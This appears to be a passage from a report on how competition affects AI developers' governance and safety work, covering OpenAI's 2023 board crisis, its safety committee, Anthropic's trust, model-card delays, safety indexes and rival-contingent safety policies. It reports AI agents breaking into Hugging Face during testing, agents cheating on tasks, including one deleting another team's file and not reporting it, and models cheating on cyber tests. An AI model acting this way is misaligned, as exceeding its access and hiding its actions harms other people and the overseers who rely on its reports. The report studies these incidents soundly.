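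The same reasoning could have helped the board. If most employees had expected their colleagues to stay, staying would have been the better choice for them too.

The number of signatures may also overstate how much the staff trusted Altman. Toner later said many employees feared retaliation if they didn't support him. Rosie Campbell, the former safety researcher who testified at the Musk trial, said she had understood Altman's return to be "the best way for OpenAI to not disintegrate", according to a news report that Sarkariforms reposted. An employee could think this without believing the board was wrong about him.

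### Money, computers and customers

Employees also had money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a share sale that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. At that price, a 0.01% stake was worth $8.6 million. The Information reported that Altman's firing had put the sale at risk, and Bloomberg reported that Thrive was among the investors seeking his return. The sale went ahead once he was back.

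These shares gave employees a reason to want Altman back, but also a reason not to carry out their threat to leave. Microsoft had offered to match their salaries, which would not have replaced their stakes in an $86 billion company. Many of them would have lost a lot of money in a mass departure, so a bolder board might have refused to give in.

Microsoft's influence went beyond its job offers. It was investing $10 billion in OpenAI, partly as computing credits. These were useful only while Microsoft kept providing the machines, so OpenAI could not easily train another frontier model without Microsoft's goodwill. Microsoft could also have supplied computers to Altman's new team.

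OpenAI's customers were also considering other suppliers. More than a hundred of them contacted Anthropic during the crisis, according to The Information, and others approached Google, Microsoft and the Canadian developer Cohere. Cohere was also trying to recruit OpenAI's staff.

The directors' duty to OpenAI's mission also gave them a reason to give way. If they had held out and the staff had left, the same people would have built much the same models at Microsoft, where no nonprofit board could stop them. A board that cared only about safety could reasonably conclude that it would have more influence over Altman at OpenAI than at Microsoft.

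### How much of this came from competition

| Pressure on the board | Would it have existed without rival developers? |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's offer to hire the staff | Probably not on that scale |
| Customers ready to switch | No |
| Fear of losing ground during the turmoil | No |
| Employees' stake in the share sale | Yes |
| Dependence on Microsoft's computers | Yes, though racing increased the need for them |
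| The board's silence about its reasons | Yes |

Microsoft is the hardest to classify because it was OpenAI's partner and might have hired the staff simply to protect its investment. But a company that did not want to compete in AI would have had little use for 700 people who knew how to build it. The offer was believable because Microsoft needed frontier models and had rivals, such as Google, that were building their own.

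The failed merger shows how competition can limit both a board's choices and its opponents' fears. Anthropic could have supplied a chief executive and experienced researchers who might have kept OpenAI running. But a merger would have put OpenAI's staff under a competitor's leaders, which could have driven more employees to Microsoft.

Competition therefore explains the staff's ability to leave better than it explains why they wanted Altman back. They wanted him back partly because of the value of their shares, partly out of loyalty and partly because the directors told them so little. Staff at a monopoly could have revolted for the same reasons.

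### Whether an explanation would have saved the board

The directors gave no examples of Altman's alleged lack of candour. According to an internal memo to staff, obtained by Axios, the firing was not a response to "malfeasance". Employees therefore knew very little about why he was fired. Even Shear said he would investigate why the board had removed Altman.

Sutskever's memo had given the directors plenty of examples. If they had described one or two incidents on Friday, such as the claim about GPT-4 Turbo's safety review, some employees might have hesitated before signing the letter. An early explanation would also have affected what employees expected of one another, which mattered more before hundreds had signed.

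But the people who knew most about the complaints did not keep backing the board. Murati tried to bring Altman back that weekend, though she later testified that he was "creating chaos" and was at times deceptive, according to Khaleej Times. Sutskever signed the letter even though he had written the case against Altman. If the evidence did not keep their support, a summary of it probably wouldn't have persuaded hundreds of people who knew less and had shares to sell.

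An explanation could also have exposed the employees who had complained, and because several of the accusations were second-hand, Altman could have disputed them in public within hours.

The board would probably have won better terms if it had been more open. To keep Altman out, the directors also needed to show employees that OpenAI would survive without him, and that required a successor the staff would follow. They seem to have expected Murati to be that person, but by Sunday she wanted a new board.

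### OpenAI's safety committee

In October 2025, OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, which required the consent of the attorneys general of California and Delaware. They obtained 20 concessions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by lawyers and campaigners critical of the conversion, goes through them one by one.

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds a special class of stock that lets it appoint and remove the corporation's directors. The corporation needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission or sell major assets. When deciding on safety and security, directors may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. That rule should also cover the Foundation's own stake, which is worth close to $200 billion and would lose value if a delay hurt the company.

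Under the agreements with the attorneys general, the Safety and Security Committee, a group of the Foundation's directors, can require safeguards and halt a model's release. OpenAI made the committee independent in 2024, with Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, as chair. The other members then were D'Angelo, retired general Paul Nakasone and lawyer Nicole Seligman, according to The Decoder. Kolter told the Associated Press, in an interview published by Fortune (2025), that the committee's concerns ranged from existential risks to "the entire swath of safety and security issues".

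The committee has used this power, at least in a mild form. Kolter testified at the Musk trial in May 2026 that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay". He said the committee had also delayed models on many other occasions by asking for more information before its final review. He said nobody had pushed back.

This is the best public evidence that a body outside OpenAI's management can slow a release. It is hard to judge how strong it is, because Kolter did not say which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. A company can easily accept a three-day delay to an unimportant model, so the lack of pushback would mean much more if the committee held back a major model for three months while Google launched its own. OpenAI also delayed GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after its own researchers raised security concerns, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI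 delays latest model over security concerns* (2026).

Even so, the power to delay one model has an advantage over the power to dismiss a popular founder, which the 2023 board used. A dismissal forces employees to choose sides, whereas a delay leaves their leader, their jobs and most of their shares' value in place, so few would resign over three more weeks of testing. A board that can order small delays is less likely to have to choose between doing nothing and risking the whole company.

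The committee's weaknesses have more to do with information. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the corporation. As of September 2026 the Foundation had no chief executive either. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the corporation "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization".

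In September, every Foundation director except Kolter was also a director of the corporation. OpenAI had promised that by late October a second director would serve only on the Foundation's board. The two directors it appointed in July joined both boards, and each runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer.

The attack on Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 shows why information matters. OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity by its AI agents to a security test on 27 June, but advised that stopping the test "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI patched it and resumed its tests three days later. After the agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI took a week to realise its own models were responsible.

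OpenAI has said that the committee will oversee the investigation, but not whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warnings. The model involved was still in testing, so a power that applied only to releases could not have prevented the attack. The committee's approval right covers the corporation's safety and security actions more generally, but OpenAI has not published the contract or explained how broadly it interprets those words.

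OpenAI's planned share offering raises the question of whether these rights will last. Not For Private Gain calls on the company to confirm that the Foundation and the committee will keep their powers once the public can buy shares.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic held its share offering on 19 November 2026, almost exactly three years after Altman's firing. In *As Anthropic Goes Public*, Stokel-Walker (2026) asks who can say no at the company when profit and responsible development conflict. The answer involves two groups, each holding one special share.

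The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of Anthropic's board. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company. In October they were Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, a national security expert; Ben Bernanke, a former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist. A fifth seat was empty.

The second share belongs to a company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders. It carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose. New stock cannot dilute it. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that if most of the founders cannot agree, the share's votes follow those of public shareholders. Unlike the trust's share, which never expires, the founders' share lapses once the group has had fewer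 than three founders for 90 days.

Neither group approves individual models. According to the prospectus, as reported in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. To stop a release, they have to rely on the directors they elected or replace those directors with others who will act.

The trust's directors have not always held a majority on the board. Before the offering, the trust could elect four of seven directors, but one of those seats was vacant in early October, leaving three directors elected by the trust and three by shareholders. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) notes that the chief executive breaks ties, so Dario Amodei could have decided a split vote.

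The offering made one earlier criticism less convincing. In June, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) reported a warning from Harvard Law that investors might be able to override Anthropic's mission. Under the structure Anthropic later adopted, holders of public shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote. Amazon and Google mostly hold non-voting shares.

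Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that Anthropic's founders and employees together can still overrule the trust. Employees have their own class of stock, which votes only on certain limited matters. If Mowshowitz is right, founders and staff could defeat the trust by vote, much as OpenAI's staff made its board give way in 2023 with a letter and a job offer from Microsoft. The trust agreement is not public, so outsiders cannot see every way the trust could be changed or dissolved.

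Anthropic's directors also have a looser duty than OpenAI's. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says they must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and responsible AI development for humanity's long-term benefit. They may put safety first, but when deciding whether a model is too dangerous, they must still weigh investors' losses, which OpenAI's directors are not supposed to consider in that decision.

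### What Anthropic told investors about its rivals

The prospectus also indicates how much room the directors would have to slow down. On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic said that it would not limit the pace of frontier development alone and that the whole industry had to do so. In his account, Anthropic's main business plan was to build AI that improves itself, and it expected to lose to its rivals if it failed to do so.

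Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so this was not necessarily a forecast. Anthropic has since delayed one training run. But a director who wanted to stop work on self-improving AI would now be opposing a plan the company has described to investors as essential.

Anthropic's finances could help such a director or make the job harder. Mowshowitz reports that the company had $131 billion on hand and was generating cash, so it could survive a late launch much more easily than OpenAI could have in 2023. But it had also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, and at that rate the commitments equal almost 12 years of sales. Anthropic needs to keep growing quickly to pay for them, and a long halt would threaten that growth.

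Investors and partners can also have influence without voting rights. Microsoft could not vote to reinstate Altman at OpenAI in 2023, but it still influenced the outcome. A falling share price could put similar pressure on Anthropic's directors, since many of its employees hold shares. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) suggests that investors test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target.

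The trust has not yet faced a public test of this kind. Its position may strengthen with time, because once enough founders leave, their share will lapse and the trust will be the main power over the board. However, Mowshowitz thinks the trustees look better suited to good corporate governance than to AI safety.

### Companies without a separate body

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have no equivalent of OpenAI's committee or Anthropic's trust. Google DeepMind is part of Google, so its leaders answer to executives there. Mark Zuckerberg controls more than half the votes at Meta while owning less than 15% of the shares. Musk has extra votes at SpaceX, which now owns xAI.

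Founder control is common in the technology industry. Lichtenberg notes that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Founder control can even make a halt easier. If Zuckerberg decided a model was too dangerous, he could shelve it without persuading a committee, and investors could not vote him out for doing so.

But no one at Meta can force Zuckerberg to wait. The directors can advise him to, but he controls most of the shareholder votes that could replace them. Safety then depends on his judgement and on how much he minds falling behind competitors.

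### What a board needs besides the law

To stop something, a board has to know about it in time, give reasons that staff and the public will accept, keep enough employees to run the company afterwards, and have someone ready to lead them. In 2023, OpenAI's directors had the legal authority to act but met few of these requirements.

Competition among developers does the most damage to a board's support among staff. When several companies want the same researchers, employees can easily find work elsewhere, and a board that angers them can lose the company within days. Competition also makes it harder to replace a chief executive. The people best able to run a frontier developer mostly work for competitors, and a newcomer would have to calm the staff while keeping up with the other companies.

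Competition has less to do with how well a board is informed. A monopoly's chief executive can also mislead the directors, and OpenAI could give its safety committee full-time investigators without losing ground to Google. Competition does somewhat limit how fully a board can explain its decisions in public. A board that explains why it has delayed a model may reveal to rivals what the model can do, or how long they have to catch up, but it can usually describe a broken safety procedure without revealing much.

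Before a crisis, boards can agree on a successor whom senior staff already trust and make short delays routine, so that holding back a model does not look like an attempt to take over the company. They cannot do much about the job offers, which would be less persuasive if rivals were also required to stop, or if employees believed the board was right and refused to leave.

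## How rivalry has affected safety work at other developers

OpenAI's compressed tests and its board's defeat may have resulted from competition, or only from how OpenAI was run. Comparing OpenAI with other developers helps separate these explanations, because those developers have different owners, leaders and boards but many of the same competitors. Comparing a single company before and after a rival's launch also helps.

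### Google and Microsoft in early 2023

Google had built chatbots before ChatGPT came out but had not offered them to the general public. After OpenAI launched ChatGPT, Google hurried to release its own chatbot, Bard, announcing it on 6 February 2023 and opening it to the public in March. Sundar Pichai was chief executive throughout, and the same two founders held most of the votes, so the best explanation for the hurry is a rival's success.

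In April 2023, Bloomberg reported that some Google staff had objected to launching Bard, the company's chatbot. One employee who tried it before the launch called it "a pathological liar". Bloomberg also reported that Jen Gennai, who led Google's AI reviews, had overruled a risk evaluation in which members of the review team said Bard wasn't ready. Gennai responded that senior leaders had agreed on a limited, experimental launch. If Bloomberg's account is right, the reviewers had time to reach a conclusion but no power to act on it, so more weeks of testing would have achieved little.

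Microsoft had started this contest on purpose. It added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing, on 7 February, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that "a race starts today". He said of Google in an interview that he wanted people to know "we made them dance". Within days, users were posting examples of the chatbot insulting people and declaring its love for them, mostly in long conversations, and Microsoft limited each conversation to five questions.

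Competition made Google afraid of falling behind, but it gave Microsoft an opportunity. Microsoft had only a small share of the search market, so it could gain much more than it could lose by releasing a flawed chatbot.

### The late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, although it had promised at the Seoul summit a year earlier to report publicly on its models' capabilities and risks. It soon offered the model to all its free users, saying on X that it wanted to get the model into more hands "asap". According to Time, Google published a short card 22 days after the release. On 28 April it added a 17-page document about specific tests, which had found significant but not yet dangerous improvements in areas such as hacking.

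Google first explained the missing model card by saying that the model was "experimental" and that the card would come with the full launch. In April, it told Fortune (2025) that it had tested the model before releasing it.

In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter calling the delay "a troubling breach of trust" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). They asked Google to publish its reports on a fixed timetable, name its outside testers and count a model as deployed once the public can use it. Google replied that it was keeping its promises and that a government body, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), had tested the model. But Google told Time that it had given AISI the model only after the release, so those tests could not have affected the launch.

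*Open Letter Background Information*, by PauseAI, the campaign group that published the letter, accuses Google of breaking the spirit of its promise to publish safety information and explicitly breaking another promise by not saying whether governments had tested the model. This accusation is narrower than the one in the headlines.

Because the report was late, outsiders could not check Google's judgement while millions of people were starting to use the model, though the delay doesn't show that Google skipped tests. Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as brief as Google's, and OpenAI's safety report for its Deep Research tool was also late, by 22 days. Competition could explain similar lapses at three companies within a few months, but a simpler explanation also fits, which is that nobody would punish a company for publishing late.

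Google's next major release went better. Goldman (2025), in *Google releases its heavily hyped Gemini 3 AI in a sweeping rollout*, reports that the model card leaked on the morning of the launch, 18 November 2025. Google DeepMind published its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), which is more detailed than the model card, the same month. Mowshowitz still complained that Google had not named its outside testers.

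Later Gemini documents have been less informative. Google published a card for Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026, but *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* objects that the card only summarised the tests for severe risks. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* relied on the Gemini 3 Pro report because Flash, a smaller model, was less capable. In July 2026 Google DeepMind still listed a full safety report only for Gemini 3 Pro.

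Google published its report on time in November 2025, though it was under at least as much competitive pressure as in March, so competition evidently didn't make late reports unavoidable. The lawmakers' criticism and the European Union's documentation rules for AI models, which took effect in August 2025, may each have helped.

### Anthropic's launches

Anthropic's decision not to release Claude in 2022 let OpenAI introduce the public to chatbots. By one widely quoted estimate, ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users in January 2023, two months before Anthropic released Claude. Nobody knows how many of them Claude would have attracted, but Anthropic probably lost a great deal of revenue and public recognition by being second. Other companies may have learned from this that delaying a release is expensive.

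Bloomberg reported that a safety question arose at Anthropic days before the company released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. Anthropic released the model with its standard safeguards and wrote in the system card that its next model might well need stricter ones. In May it applied those stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons.

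Adding safeguards let Anthropic respond to a warning without giving up a launch. This compromise is sensible if the safeguards work, and a company with close rivals will much prefer it to waiting. It also requires the company to know what the finished model can do. Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) credits Anthropic with running its final safety tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the released version, but notes that the company did not test whether the model could help with chemical weapons.

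In April 2026 Anthropic restricted its Mythos model to selected partners, giving up wider sales while its rivals were close behind. The decision is better evidence of restraint than a published policy. But Anthropic could still earn money from the partners and use the model in its own research, so it gave up less than it would have by shelving the model.

### xAI, Meta and DeepSeek

xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report. Time wrote in late August that there still wasn't one, although the model card that xAI published carries the date 20 August, six weeks after the launch. xAI has since published a fuller safety framework. But reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that no procedure tied xAI's danger thresholds to its decisions about releasing models, and they saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team. Elon Musk, who controls xAI, has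 warned about dangerous AI for longer than most of his competitors have. A leader's stated fears are evidently a poor guide to how the company behaves.

Meta has moved in the other direction, from a brief card for Llama 4 in 2025 to a Safety & Preparedness Report for Muse Spark in 2026. A good test of such documents, suggested by Samadi in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, is whether an outsider can follow the reasoning from a measured behaviour to a safety claim, then to the safeguards and the remaining risk. Approaching legal deadlines in the United States and Europe are a plausible reason for the improvement. Neither a new leader nor an easier market can explain it, because Mark Zuckerberg ran Meta when it released both models and the company still had competitors.

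The Chinese developer DeepSeek has no published safety framework, though this is weaker evidence about its safety practices than it would be for a developer in California. An earlier edition of the Future of Life Institute's index, *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), cautions that it grades self-governance, which is less common among Chinese companies, partly because China already regulates advanced AI. But one DeepSeek model complied with nearly all the malicious requests in CAISI's test, and regulation does not explain that result.

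### How reviewers grade the companies

The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology. For the July 2026 edition of its index, it used public documents and a survey of the companies to collect evidence on nine companies up to 3 June. Seven experts graded each company in six areas, covering 37 indicators, and the institute averaged their grades. The table shows the overall results and three of the areas.

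| Company | Overall grade (score) | December 2025 | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | C+ | B- | B |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | C+ | C | C- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D | F | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | F | D- | D- |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | D- | D | F |
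| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | D | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | Not graded | F | F | F |

The gap between the top and bottom scores is large. Anthropic scores two full grades above xAI, although both are American companies selling similar products. Small changes in score mean much less. OpenAI missed the 2.3 needed to keep its C+ by 0.02 points, a difference that one slightly stricter reviewer could explain.

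The reviewers also recommend that OpenAI end its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group. They could not tell which body at Google DeepMind, if any, can halt a release without the executives' agreement. The two companies have very different structures, but in both, the people who want to launch may also make the final decision.

The index has several weaknesses as a measure of safety. Each expert chose how much weight to give the evidence, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential. The index also rewards disclosure, so a company with excellent tests that publishes little would score badly, while one that publishes a lot could score higher than it should. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that the scores don't certify how safely any particular model behaves.

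### How often their agents cheat

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched on 1 December 2026, comes closer to measuring that behaviour. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for safety and security, ran 20 models on tasks where they could cheat. In one task, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

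Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the test covers 25 scenarios, with five runs of each variant. The results differ enormously:

| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Google's Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
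| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| xAI's Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The open-weight group includes models from the Chinese companies Z.ai and Moonshot, according to the Ukrainian site InternetUA (2026).

The exact order near the top is uncertain, as the margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. But margins of that size could not explain the gap between 4% and 50%.

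Gray Swan also has ties to the companies it tests. It sells private evaluations to AI developers, though it pays for the public ones itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest. Its co-founder Zico Kolter chairs OpenAI's safety committee, and OpenAI's model ranked first. Gray Swan publishes its results but keeps the test questions private so that developers can't train on them, which makes the scores harder for outsiders to check.

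A model that rarely cheats is not necessarily safe in other ways. Google's newest models were among the most resistant to indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. The tracker also measures how often an attacker can get help with biological weapons in a single attempt, which is 2.9% of the time for GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker making ten attempts would succeed at least once about a quarter of the time against Astra and nearly half the time against Neon.

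### Why companies in the same race behave differently

Competition alone doesn't explain how much companies care about safety, because companies in the same market have very different records. One company's best agent cheats in fewer than one run in a hundred, while a competitor's cheats in half of them. Grades for governance range from B to F. OpenAI and Anthropic are among the leading developers and evidently still have enough time and money to train models that seldom cheat, so a rival whose model cheats much more often can't simply blame competition.

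Leadership doesn't explain the differences very well either. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, though both come from one company with the same owner and executives. That gap of almost 55 percentage points is nearly as wide as the gap between the best and worst models in the test. Anthropic's models also vary, from 4.1% to 14.1%.

Training methods probably explain part of the gap. The Decoder reports that every frontier model UK AISI tested tried to cheat on cybersecurity tests, and AISI's research suggests that how often a model cheats depends on its developer's training methods as well as its capability. AISI used an AI monitor to detect cheating and treats its figures as minimum estimates because the monitor may have missed some cases.

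Google's practice of relying on a stronger model's safety report for a less capable model can miss bad behavior. The less capable model is unlikely to have dangerous abilities that the stronger one lacks, but it can easily behave worse.

People who blame competition can answer that some developers face more pressure than others. In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams that are behind have more reason to skip precautions. Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash came from companies that were trailing OpenAI and Anthropic. Google was well behind the leaders in early September, when Gemini 3.8 Flash was its recent model. Its agents cheated less after Gemini 4 had brought it closer to the leaders.

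This explanation fits the pattern, but so does a less worrying one. The best researchers may build models that are both more capable and better behaved, in which case a company's position in the race would not determine whether its models are safe. If a leading company fell behind while keeping the same researchers and methods, and its safety work then got worse, competitive pressure would be the more likely cause.

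Cheating may also be the wrong measure of how rivalry affects safety work, since customers notice it and competition should therefore discourage it. Safeguards against biological weapons are a harder test because they mainly protect people who aren't customers. GPT-6.2 Astra does better than Gemini 4 Neon on both, by a factor of about two on these safeguards and ten on cheating. The smaller gap on safeguards would fit with competition rewarding reliability more than protection for people who aren't customers, but two models are too few to establish this.

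Another argument is that competition keeps everyone's standards low, even if some companies do better than others. When the December 2025 index came out, Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, said the lack of regulation put AI companies in "a race to the bottom against each other", according to a newspaper report reposted by Magzter. No company has scored above a C+ since. The best grade for existential safety, the index's category for AI that could escape human control, is a D+.

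Low grades everywhere could also mean that the reviewers are demanding or that the science is hard, which it would be even without competition.

Similar changes at several companies are better evidence of competition's effects than low safety grades are. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. The companies have different owners, leaders and grades, but some of them explained the change by citing what their competitors might do.

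## How safety policies allow for competitors' behaviour

A company can commit to a precaution unconditionally or make the commitment depend on what its competitors do. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta have all published rules that take competitors into account, but the rules differ in what a rival must do to trigger a change and in who decides whether it has done so.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

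In its 2018 Charter, a statement of principles, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race "without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, and to help that project instead. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but it suggested that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

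Under this promise, OpenAI would stop competing, rather than speed up, if a rival came close to building AGI. *Planning for AGI and beyond* listed the promise, along with the cap on investors' returns, among the ways OpenAI had aligned its incentives with a good outcome. But the Charter also committed OpenAI to staying "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", so the company planned to compete hard until a rival reached that point.

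At least one writer thinks OpenAI should already have stopped competing. *Based on its own charter, OpenAI should surrender the race*, a summary of the argument on daily.dev, says the charter's condition for stopping was technically met because Altman's forecasts put AGI about two years away and OpenAI's models trailed Anthropic's and Google's on leaderboards.

It is a stretch to say that this triggers the OpenAI Charter's commitment to stop competing with a rival and help it. A forecast that AGI is two years away doesn't show who will build it, and a lead of a few points doesn't give one company a better-than-even chance. OpenAI would also have to accept that its rival was careful and had good values, and the Charter gives nobody else the power to decide this. With Anthropic and Google both ahead, it isn't obvious which one OpenAI should help, since joining Anthropic would leave Google in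 the race. The commitment suits a race with one careful project far in front, because in a close race every company can reasonably say that nobody is about to win.

OpenAI published new principles in April 2026. An article reposted by index.vn calls them a 180-degree shift from the approach to competition in OpenAI's Charter. The new principles mention AGI twice, compared with 12 times in the Charter.

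### When OpenAI can lower its safeguards

The *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the earliest version of OpenAI's safety framework, set fixed limits. The company could release a model only if its risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and could develop it further only if that risk was "high" or lower.

OpenAI replaced these limits in April 2025. A model with High capability, meaning it could significantly increase existing risks of severe harm, now needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" those risks before release. A model with Critical capability, which could create a new kind of threat, needs them during development too.

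The new version also has a section on what other developers do. According to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, another company might develop or release a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI could then lower the safeguards it requires for that type of capability, but only if it:

- rigorously confirms that this has happened
- judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
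- publicly acknowledges the change
- keeps its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support this claim

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the change, mentions only systems that a rival releases. The framework itself also covers systems that a rival has developed but not released, which are much harder for outsiders to check.

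The clause drew criticism within a day, Fortune (2025) reported. The promise to stay more protective than the other developer is weak when that developer has almost no safeguards, because a few safeguards would be enough to keep it. Safety therefore depends mostly on the condition about overall risk.

Suppose an attacker tries both OpenAI's model and a rival's, and each has an independent chance of helping. OpenAI's model has a 10% chance, which would rise to 40% if OpenAI loosened its safeguards.

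| Chance that the rival's model helps | Attacker gets help, OpenAI strict | Attacker gets help, OpenAI looser |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95.5% | 97% |
| 50% | 55% | 70% |

OpenAI remains more protective than its rival in both cases, but loosening its safeguards makes little difference only when the rival's safeguards almost never work. If the rival's safeguards work half the time, OpenAI's decision to loosen its own adds 15 percentage points to the attacker's chances of success.

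OpenAI also considers competitors in its ordinary decisions. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models and the public evidence about how well those companies protect them. The four conditions do not apply to this comparison. A rival's weak safeguards could therefore make OpenAI's look sufficient without OpenAI formally lowering its requirements or announcing a change.

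OpenAI's leaders make the final decision in either case. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) argue in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* that the framework does not commit the company to any particular practice for reducing risk.

The framework's text may soon change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI said in August 2026 it was rewriting the framework. Two weeks later, OpenAI rated its Astra model Critical, the first model to reach that level. In late September, OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working on a framework for the safety evidence it should have before continuing a major training run.

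### Anthropic's promise to pause

The original version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" (quoted in PC Gamer) if its safety procedures could not keep up. In October 2024 Anthropic restated this as a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

Anthropic now says its old policy applied "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". That is broadly right, but a footnote in the version in force in 2025 made an exception for competitors' behaviour, so OpenAI's clause was not entirely new. Anthropic could lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection and the extra risk from Anthropic's own models would be small.

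Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund call this its most significant revision so far. The new version drops the promise to pause and divides safety measures into two lists: those Anthropic plans to take whatever its rivals do, and more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic "cannot commit to following" alone.

Anthropic also added a Frontier Safety Roadmap and Risk Reports. The roadmap sets public goals, which Anthropic says are not hard commitments. The reports, published every three to six months, explain the dangers of the company's models and why it thinks the benefits justify them.

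Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, lists the promises that depend on what rivals do in an appendix. These promises use "highly capable" to mean a model that crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will very soon have, a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay development and release until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
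| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make that argument | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, delaying if necessary |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

Neither promise to delay covers a close race in which some companies are careful and others are not. For cases outside these two promises, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing. Yet the industry today looks much like such a race, and competitive pressure is likely to be strongest under these conditions.

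Anthropic considers its threshold for a highly capable model met if AI could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it sees or expects AI progress to double in speed, plausibly because of automation. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic told investors on 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, Anthropic had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain.

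METR had already thought it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had crossed the line, though it agreed that their catastrophic risk was low (METR, 2026, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). But the promise to delay also requires clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. That evidence would be hard to find, because OpenAI's best model is about level with Anthropic's on some indexes. Anthropic has since paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

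### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

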